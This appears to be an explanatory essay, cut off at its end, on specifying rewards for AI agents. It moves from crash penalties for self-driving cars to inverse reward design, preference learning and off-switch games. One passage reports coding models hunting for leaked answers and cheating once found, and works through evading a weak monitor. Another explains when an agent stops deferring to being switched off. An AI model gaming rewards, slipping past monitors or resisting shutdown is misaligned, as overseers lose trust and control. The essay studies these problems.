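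People drive far more safely than that. *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2017) gives US crash rates by age for 2014 and 2015. For the average vehicle in 2024, one can combine the 3,294 billion miles driven, from *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, with the 10.9 million vehicles in police-reported crashes that the National Safety Council lists for that year. The figure for drunk teenagers is rougher because it assumes, as Knox and colleagues do, that a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more multiplies the crash risk by 37.

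| Driver | Kilometres per crash |
|---|---|
| Car at the break-even point of the example | 1,000 |
| Drunk 16–17-year-old | About 3,000 |
| 16–17-year-old | About 112,000 |
| Average US vehicle, 2024 | About 484,000 |
| 60–69-year-old | About 668,000 |

The human figures cover only crashes reported to the police. If NSC's estimate of unreported crashes is included, the average vehicle crashes about once every 228,000 km. Still, the car in the example could crash about three times as often as even a drunk teenager before parking became the better choice.

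The penalty need not be 484,000, the number we would get by copying the average human crash rate. Most people think driving is worth the risk at that rate, so they must value the benefits of driving 484,000 km more than they mind one crash. Knox and colleagues suggest taking very rough bounds from the law, since US states let 16-year-olds drive but ban drunk driving. In the example, those bounds put the penalty between about 3,000 and 112,000.

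Another way to set the penalty is to price deaths and travel in dollars. Knox and colleagues point out that the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, the 39,254 deaths in 6.18 million police-reported crashes in 2024 come to about $74,000 per crash. If a kilometre of travel is worth $1 to the passengers, deaths alone justify a penalty of about 74,000, and injuries and repairs would raise it. People can dispute both prices because they are stated explicitly.

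### What researchers have rewarded

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. For nine, they could compare the return from staying parked with the return from driving normally and crashing halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. Under one of those seven, a car earned 1 for every metre of progress and lost at most 0.00002 for collision damage. Crashing halfway through a 1 km trip earned about 501, and staying parked earned 0.

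The other two rewards put parking ahead of a certain crash, but only just. One was for crossing an intersection, with −0.01 for each fifth of a second, −10 for a crash and +1 for getting across. By Knox and colleagues' estimates, a car that waited until time ran out after 20 seconds would get −1, one that crossed in 4 seconds would get 0.8, and one that crashed halfway would get −10.1. If p is the probability of crossing safely, trying is better than waiting when

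0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) > −1,

which means p above 0.835. The car should go even if it crashes on almost one attempt in six.

Over the 20 metres of the crossing, this amounts to a crash every 0.11 km. The comparison with human drivers is a little unfair, because intersections are more dangerous than open road, but no sensible person would accept a crash on every sixth crossing. The most cautious of the nine rewards breaks even at one crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues say this is 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager crashes, though the ratio calculated from the table is nearer 3,000.

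These numbers don't mean that the trained cars crashed every kilometre. Under the first reward, a completed trip earned 1,003, twice as much as a crash halfway, so a car that could drive safely would earn more by doing so. The reward favours driving even when the car can't drive safely, for instance in thick fog, and ought to stay parked. All nine projects were research, one of them on a racing video game, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies now put on the road.

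A beginner crashes so often that a realistic penalty could teach the car never to move, so a researcher might use a small penalty to help it learn. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can instead start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the driving improves. Both methods let the designer base the final penalty on how bad a crash is rather than on how the penalty affects training.

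### Which changes leave the best policy alone?

Elkan proved that rescaling the costs of a single decision, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the choice. For an agent, only rescaling always leaves choices unchanged. According to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, adding a constant to every reward is safe if all the possible sequences from a given situation have the same length. Trips to a destination vary in length, so they don't meet this condition.

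Suppose a car gets a reward of −1 for every minute until it arrives, and can take a 10-minute route or a 15-minute one. The returns are −10 and −15, so the shorter route is better. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each minute, perhaps to avoid negative numbers, the returns become 10 and 15. The longer route now has the higher return, and never arriving has an even higher one.

Limiting the size of rewards can do even more damage. Suppose a crash gets −1,000,000 and arrival gets +1, but the training software limits every reward to the range from −1 to 1. A crash then subtracts only as much as an arrival adds, so setting out has a higher average reward than staying parked whenever the car is more likely to arrive than to crash.

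Designers often add rewards as hints, which is called reward shaping. If a car gets +1 for each kilometre it moves towards its destination and nothing for moving away, it can drive back and forth and collect rewards forever. Subtracting 1 for each kilometre it moves away fixes this, because the rewards over a loop then add up to zero.

Potential-based shaping, which Knox credits to a 1999 paper by Ng and others, generalises this remedy. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

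γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1, and the hints over a whole trip add up to the last potential minus the first. If every ending has the same potential, every trip from a given start gets the same total from the hints, so they can't affect which policy is best. A car that crashes after 5 km must therefore give back the 5 points it collected on the way. Otherwise the hints would pay for part of the crash.

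Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers used shaping. Some of the rewards encouraged cars to stay in the centre of the lane or avoid changing lanes, which is usually good driving, but not when a nearby car is swerving. They had studied eight of the 13 papers closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that the shaping was harmless.

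Most designers adjust the reward until the agent behaves well. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done this, as had 92% of the 24 experts in a later survey that Knox reports. The survey's companion experiments found that the best reward for one learning algorithm or task could be a worse choice for another. So a reward that produced good driving after a short training run may not do so after a longer one.

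### Leaving something out of the reward

A reward can be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different fix. The weights are wrong if the reward subtracts 1,000 for a crash when it should subtract 74,000. A term is missing if the reward leaves out the sickness passengers feel when the car brakes hard. The measurement is faulty if the reward counts kilometres on the odometer, because a car can add kilometres by driving in circles without taking passengers to their destination.

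*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that omitting a term from a reward function can be very harmful even if the rest is right. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the agent is given a proxy reward that includes fewer than L of them. Increasing any attribute is good for people but uses more of some limited resource. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

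The paper's example is a website that recommends content. The true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True utility |
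|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent improves both the proxy and the true utility, so a designer who tested it only briefly would see no problem. Then the proxy keeps rising while the true utility falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that, if the process converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If any diversity were left, for example, the agent could give it up and use the freed resources to gain a little more revenue.

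How bad this is depends on how low the attributes can go. Suppose earning revenue r lowers well-being by r² units, and the true utility is revenue plus well-being, or r − r². If well-being can't fall below −4, the agent stops at r = 2 with a utility of −2. If it can fall to −100, the agent stops at r = 10 with a utility of −90. More generally, the second theorem shows that the agent will end up at or below any given level of utility if one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

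That theorem needs a condition on trade-offs. For any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the state impossible or lower its utility below u. The condition fails if each extra unit of revenue always reduces well-being by one unit, because the total then stays the same however far the agent goes. It holds in the example with r² because each extra unit of revenue reduces well-being by more than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition some incomplete proxy avoids the guaranteed loss.

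The theorem describes the end result of unlimited optimisation, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the harm will start. It is also of little use for omitted features that don't trade off against the proxy. Leaving the car's colour out of a driving reward is harmless, because changing colour can't make the car arrive sooner. Leaving out passenger comfort can be harmful, because harder braking and faster cornering do save time.

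The agent in the theorem also keeps the same reward forever. In the website example, someone who stopped the agent partway would have kept the utility of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can guarantee improvement by repeatedly choosing a new proxy from the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. For this to work, the agent must waste nothing and change the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also notice when well-being is falling, even though they never managed to put it in the reward.

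### Can the reward wait until after training?

An omnipredictor lets hospitals apply their own costs to a finished model. The closest equivalent for an agent is to learn how the world works without any reward, which researchers call reward-free exploration, and then work out a policy when somebody supplies a reward. This is straightforward in a small world. If a town has 100 junctions with four exits each, a taxi can try all 400 exits, record where each leads, and then plan the best route for any reward that depends on the junctions it visits.

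A car with cameras faces far too many situations to record separately. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to handle environments of this size. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) quotes the usual definition, in which the agent first learns a compact description of its environment from examples that contain no rewards. It must then produce a good policy as soon as it is given a reward function, with no further planning or learning.

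Successor features are one of the most popular ways to do this. They rely on an assumption that *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) states plainly, that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ₁ might be minutes of travel and φ₂ crashes, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each matters. During training the agent learns ψ₁, ψ₂, …, the expected future total of each feature under a policy. These totals don't depend on the weights, so the policy's expected return for any weights is w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …, which takes almost no time to calculate.

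Suppose a fast policy takes 20 minutes per trip and crashes once in 5,000 trips, while a careful one takes 30 minutes and crashes once in 20,000. If the reward is −1 per minute and −10,000 per crash, the fast policy has an expected return of −22 per trip and the careful one −30.5. If the crash penalty is 100,000 instead, the expected returns are −40 and −35. The careful policy is better when the penalty exceeds about 67,000, and the owner can change the penalty without retraining the car. Knox and colleagues recommend this technique for costs that actually change, such as the price of fuel.

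Now suppose the fast route wakes three people every night. The car stored totals for minutes and crashes but not for people woken, so no choice of weights will make it account for them. Training may also not have produced a quiet policy to switch to. Successor features let a designer choose the weights after training, but the designer must still list what to measure beforehand.

Newer methods learn the features from the agent's experience instead of requiring a handwritten list. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the user scores some example situations and linear regression finds the feature weights that best reproduce those scores. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) cites a result that the policy is optimal if some weighted sum of the learned features equals the reward exactly. Every reward on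 junctions in the small town meets this condition if each junction has its own feature, but a car's learned features have to leave things out, so they can't match every reward exactly.

If the learned features leave out something the user cares about, it can disappear from the reward without warning. Suppose driving at 50 km/h should carry a penalty of 10 outside a school and none elsewhere. The learned features record speed but not whether a school is nearby, and one in 100 examples of fast driving comes from outside a school. The regression can only give all fast driving the same penalty, and the best fit is 0.1. The car will slow down only very slightly, even outside the school, although the user scored every example correctly.

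*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same assumption about rewards, but still describes the aim as an agent that can solve any task in its environment. Other approaches avoid the weighted sum. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists some that learn a general model of the world and plan with it, and others that train on many random rewards to learn a code for each. These can represent more complicated rewards, but a world model can't help a planner avoid waking people if it doesn't predict whether they wake up.

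Postponing the choice still helps when the main uncertainty is the weights. A taxi company could train one car for many cities and let each city set the penalty for a crash. But the city must set the penalty before the car drives, whereas a doctor can look at each forecast before acting. The city must also know which effects to score, unless the car can infer the ones nobody mentioned.

### When the agent finds the faulty measurement

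Reward hacking is the usual name for getting a high reward without doing the intended task. Knox and colleagues think the term unfairly blames the agent, which has correctly optimised a flawed reward. Most current evidence of reward hacking comes from language models that write software. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that developers train these models by giving them a real software problem and rewarding them if their code passes a hidden set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for solving the problem correctly. If the solution is available in the test environment, copying it earns the same reward as working it out.

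Gui gave nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, three attempts at each of 20 hard problems, after removing the answers and cutting off internet access. Nearly every model still searched for an answer to copy, usually after an honest attempt had stalled, and more models did so on the harder problems.

The pattern makes sense if the models learned in training that looking for answers increases their reward. If an agent can solve a hard problem honestly 20% of the time but can find the answer 60% of the time, copying triples its expected reward. It has little to gain from copying on a problem it can solve 95% of the time. Gui argues that the models did learn this from training environments that leaked answers, but the experiment didn't vary the training, so it can't confirm this. He also counts as cheating some actions that a programmer might take for ordinary reasons, such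 as checking which software is installed, so the results may overstate how often the models cheated.

Other tests find large differences between models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper also cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of similar behaviour by OpenAI's o3 in tasks involving timing or measurement. A model that scores zero on one set of tasks may still cheat on others. Gui's figures for newer models aren't comparable with the benchmark's, because he counted failed attempts on problems he had chosen for their difficulty.

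*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on a series of text games in which they could remember earlier rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-Codex found a way to cheat, often after several honest games. Once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this setting. The exact rates are uncertain because each model had only 20 runs. The delay before cheating means that a short test could end before an agent finds the exploit.

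Changing the weights doesn't repair a faulty measurement. If the reward for passing the tests rises from 1 to 10, it rises for copying as well as for honest work. Adding a penalty for cheating helps only to the extent that the designer can detect cheating. In the example with 20% and 60%, suppose a monitor catches half of all attempts to copy, and each one caught subtracts 1 from the reward. Copying then has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so honest work has the higher expected reward. But if the agent finds a way of copying that the monitor catches only 10% of the time, the expected reward is 0.5, and training will favour that method. Removing the answers, as Gui did, is safer when the designer can find them all, because then no method of copying earns a reward.

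## Can an agent infer the costs its designer left out?

Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and usually check that it works in them. An agent that knows those situations can work out how far to trust each part of the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that agents treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, not as its definition. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce behaviour they consider good in the training environment.

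### A penalty for grass and a zero for lava

In their example, an engineer called Alice has a robot that must cross open ground to reach a target. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, and Alice is deciding whether to subtract another 2 for each step on grass. On her training map, a shortcut takes 6 steps, 4 of them on grass, and a dirt path takes 9 steps. Without the penalty, the robot takes the shortcut. With the penalty, the shortcut scores −14 and the path −9, so the robot takes the path, and Alice includes the penalty.

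If she doesn't mind grass, this was a bad choice, because by her own standards the path is 3 points worse than the shortcut. If her true penalty is 2, the path is 5 points better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this comparison into a likelihood:

P(written reward | true weights w) = exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ lists the features that the robot collects on the training map under the written reward, such as 9 steps and no grass, so w·φ is the true value of its behaviour. β measures how reliably the designer picks good rewards. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the rewards she could have written. Multiplying the likelihood by a prior gives the posterior:

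P(true weights w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

With β = 1 and only these two rewards to choose from, Alice would include the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, if her true penalty were 2. If it were zero, the probability would be 1/(1 + e³), or 4.7%. A robot that started with equal probabilities for the two cases should now assign a 95% probability to the penalty being 2.

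The training map has no lava, so Alice's view of lava doesn't affect how much she values either route. The written reward is therefore equally likely under every possible lava weight. The robot's probabilities for those weights stay the same, even though the written reward gives lava a weight of zero. The robot should trust the penalty for grass and ignore the zero for lava.

The method also discards information that Alice may have meant to give. If her true penalty were 5, she would almost certainly have preferred the written 2 to nothing, so the robot can't tell 2 from 5. Treating them alike is reasonable if she adjusted the number until the robot took the path. But if she took it from a gardener's bill for damaged lawns, the robot is ignoring good evidence because it has the wrong model of how she chose the number.

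Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean training a robot on every reward Alice could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up a random sample of those rewards. The other sums over the routes a robot could take, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the trained robot's route β times and then looking for rewards that explain the demonstrations, a task called inverse reinforcement learning.

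### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that never came on during training. In a second version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target.

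Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers either fitted a function to predict those rewards directly from the 50 numbers or trained a classifier to recognise the three known terrains and assigned the rewards to its output.

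The robot needed a planner that used its uncertainty. If the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, its average is zero, so a robot that maximises the average reward would take a 5-step route across one square of lava rather than a 12-step detour. The researchers instead drew a sample of weights from the posterior and scored each square by the worst weight in the sample. The lava route then scores −15 and the detour −12, so the robot takes the detour.

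Taking the worst case for each square was more robust than taking it once for a whole route, because it can work even if each sampled reward captures the danger of only one kind of terrain. The result also depended on the baseline for measuring rewards. If the baseline is one particular action, that action always scores zero, and the robot picks it unless another is better under every sampled reward. The researchers got the best results by comparing each square with the average features the robot had collected in training.

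Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the written reward literally. Values fitted to the raw numbers gave much the same result as the versions with indicators. Every method did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target.

The researchers picked the written rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether real designers behave as the likelihood assumes. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The method can only find rewards in the set it searches. If the robot saw each square as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants, and more inference wouldn't help.

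### Letting the agent ask

A robot that can't tell lava from gold could ask its designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from a training set, a $7 nonstop. She doesn't notice that she forgot to account for overnight flights, because the program doesn't wrongly pick one until later.

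The written reward shows only which flight Alice likes best. To learn about the others, the program asks her to choose between two deliberately poor rewards, one that would make it buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second. If the flights are otherwise alike, she must be willing to pay at least $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

The agent asks the question whose answer it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about Alice's true reward. It scores each question by its uncertainty about her answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew her true reward. The subtraction lowers the score of questions she might answer almost at random. The agent can also ask her to set one or two weights while it holds the others fixed.

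Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers, giving the agent 20 questions to narrow down up to a million candidate rewards. Twenty perfectly reliable yes-or-no answers could distinguish about a million possibilities, so the setup fairly tests how well the agent picks its questions. Well-chosen questions led to much lower regret in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design.

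The most worrying result came from a test in which the true reward included interactions between features, such as a stop being worse at night. An agent that wrongly assumed a simple weighted sum became confident after asking its questions, but still had high regret. A planner that slows down only when uncertainty is high would not slow down in this case. An agent that allowed for interactions did well, even though it asked only about weighted sums.

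An agent can't learn the weight of a feature by asking about a training environment that lacks it. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) therefore has the agent collect the environments it meets after training and ask about them in batches. Until it gets answers, it plans for the worst case or subtracts a penalty for uncertain rewards. Liampas reports that the agent adapted quickly to new features, but the tests used small grid worlds. The agent also has to notice a new feature before it can ask about it.

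### Reading costs from decisions

Sometimes nobody is available to answer questions, but there are records of people's decisions. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study how to infer the threshold c from such records, a task called inverse decision theory. Suppose an emergency doctor treats a patient with a 3% probability of a heart attack and sends home one with a 1% probability. If the doctor minimises expected loss, c lies between 1% and 3%.

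If every diagnosis were obvious, the doctor would treat the ill patients and send the others home whatever the value of c, so an observer couldn't infer c from even a million decisions. When diagnoses are uncertain, the doctor has to trade one error against the other, a choice that depends on c. Laidlaw and Russell show that uncertainty makes the inference possible in this setting, although earlier researchers had expected it to make preferences harder to infer.

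To estimate c, an observer can pick any value that fits all the recorded decisions. The estimate is within ε of c, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of decisions m satisfies

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

Here p_c measures how common close decisions are. At least a share p_c × ε of patients must have probabilities within ε above c, and at least the same share must have probabilities within ε below it. If the records include a patient from each range, the estimate must fall between those two patients' probabilities, and so within ε of c. The chance that m random patients all miss a given range is at most exp(−m p_c ε), so the chance that they miss at least one of the two ranges is at most twice that.

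If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 369 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. If close decisions are a tenth as common, it takes 3,689 decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

An error of 0.01 in estimating c is small for a doctor with c = 0.5 but large for one with c = 0.01. The second doctor's estimate could be almost zero or as high as 0.02, so the observer would learn only that a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a needless treatment. Estimating c to within 0.001 narrows this to between about 90 and 110 times as bad, but takes ten times as many decisions if close ones are equally common.

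The theorem assumes that the doctor and the observer use the same correct probabilities. This is a strong assumption, but the theorem needs it because the observer can't separate the doctor's beliefs from the costs using choices alone.

Laidlaw and Russell do allow for one kind of mistake, ignoring some of the available information. A doctor in a hurry may look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the risk is 3% based on those readings and 0.5% based on the full record, a decision to treat shows that c is at most 3%, not 0.5%. When the observer knows which readings the doctor uses, the same sample size is enough. If the observer has to infer that too, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many decisions. This result also requires a further condition on how the doctor's possible rules differ.

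The method can also reveal unequal treatment. If a hospital's decisions imply a higher threshold for uninsured patients than for insured ones, uninsured patients must be at higher risk before the hospital treats them.

### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

Laidlaw and Russell's observer has to find a single number. With long sequences of actions, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Potential-based shaping changes the reward but not the best policy, so an observer can't detect it by watching someone who always acts optimally. The ambiguity from shaping is harmless, because the agent should do the same thing under either reward.

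Other ambiguities matter once circumstances change. A commuter who takes the motorway every day may want to save time, or may dislike traffic lights. Her assistant could watch her for ten years without finding out which. If a faster road with traffic lights opens, the two explanations lead to different routes. Alice's lava weight is the same kind of unknown, and a new situation or a question would help resolve it, but more of the same data would not.

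People's mistakes make costs harder to infer. Laidlaw and Russell note that it is hard to tell bad decisions in pursuit of one goal from good decisions in pursuit of another. Someone who eats cake every night may prefer cake to losing weight or may lack willpower. An assistant that orders more cake serves that person well in the first case and badly in the second, but the purchases are the same in both. To choose between the explanations, the assistant needs some assumption about how people make mistakes.

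### Pooling people with different costs

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons. People see two answers and pick the better one, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. This is the first step of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual model assumes that each answer has a utility u, and that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

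The comparisons usually come from many people, and the model's input doesn't show who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. Wealthier students would rather read about something else.

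Suppose 80% of the users are wealthy and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 50. Mentioning it has an average utility of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the fitted utility of leaving it out is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average would be −0.4, and the chatbot would be right to leave the grant out. The comparisons would be the same in both cases, so no method could use them to determine whether the chatbot should mention the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general for unlimited comparisons. The developer would have to learn how much each group gains or loses on a common scale, which is the same information needed to choose one threshold for two hospitals.

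With more than two answers, the fitted model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. This ranking matches average utility if each answer's deviations from its own average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, as when everyone has similar tastes and makes random slips. The match fails when one answer matters far more to some people than to others, because Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences than averaging does. That hurts the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

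Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, and 40% rank B first, A second and C third. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, an average of 80%. B's average is 70%. If the minority pretend to like C more than A, A's average falls to 60%, and B comes first.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that predicts a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign to the developer that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards. They tested this on a public data set in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get harmful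 answers out of a chatbot. They also measured accuracy, the share of ordinary comparisons in which the model gave the higher score to the answer that people had found more helpful.

| Reward model | Comparisons used | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
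| Distribution, using its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, using its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the low end of its distribution roughly halved the failures of the ordinary combined model and lowered accuracy by two points. The model did not have information about which standard people used for each comparison. These figures are for reward models, not chatbots trained on them. The method works because, on a jailbreak, the answer people disagree about is usually the harmful one. A chatbot that used it for college advice could be even more likely to avoid the Pell Grant, since students disagree about that too.

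### Why an uncertain agent would accept correction

In the methods so far, people supply evidence and the agent draws conclusions. An assistance game makes them partners. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The robot does best by learning the reward from what the person does, and the person may do best by choosing actions that teach the robot.

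Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small version to study whether a robot would let somebody switch it off. The robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to its owner. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while the owner decides whether to allow it. If π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

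Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose a robot is about to throw away a pile of old papers. There is a 70% chance that throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner, and a 30% chance that she needs them and the action is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits for the owner's decision and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, because she stops the robot whenever she needs the papers. The gain from waiting, Δ, is therefore 7 − 1 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the owner is rational, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

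The robot waits because the owner's decision gives it free information about U, not because it is programmed to defer to the off switch. If she pressed the switch at random, her decision would carry no information, and the robot would do better to decide for itself.

### When the agent stops deferring

Human mistakes reduce the value of waiting. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting as long as e is below 46%. If the robot is 99% sure that she doesn't need the papers, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if e is below 2%. If this robot expects her to be wrong 5% of the time, it will throw the papers away without asking. A robot that is completely certain will do the same if there is any chance that she will make a mistake.

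When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the trade-off as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction),

where π′(U) is how quickly the owner's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and a correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty raises Δ, and so does an owner whose decisions depend more closely on U.

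A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But ignoring people is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong. If the owner needs the papers in 30% of such cases but the robot believes the figure is 1%, the robot will act without asking, which is worth 1 on average. Waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time would be worth 6.35. People want an off switch mainly in case the designer got something wrong, and the designer may also have got the robot's beliefs wrong.

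Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so the designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Uncertainty beyond what the evidence supports makes the robot defer more but choose worse, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The researchers also assume the owner is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

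A correct and uncertain robot may act without asking if it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

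| User's version | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 2.0 should agree and a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the two possible values for version 1.0 add up to −2. The average value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

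Asking would cause no trouble if the assistant could tell the user which code it had. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss to a rational person who knows everything it knows. But giving the person some more information, or letting the assistant send a limited message, sometimes makes the assistant defer less often under the best joint plan.

Two papers from 2025 also question the idealised agent and person in these games. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it but not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Either would undermine the proof, which depends on the agent expecting to gain from the owner's decision. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person with limited reasoning who may be unable to compare some options, perhaps because she has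 several utility functions. If she can't rank keeping the papers against having a tidy room, her silence doesn't show that she approves of throwing them away.

Some researchers therefore want more than uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for agents that can leave options unranked and for utilities in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that, in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game, a small set of specified utilities guarantees that the agent is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. These utilities cover truthfulness, reversible actions and whether the off switch still works. With utilities like these, an agent can defer to people without being unsure about its task, but the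 designer has to specify them correctly by hand.

### Assistance games with more goals and more people

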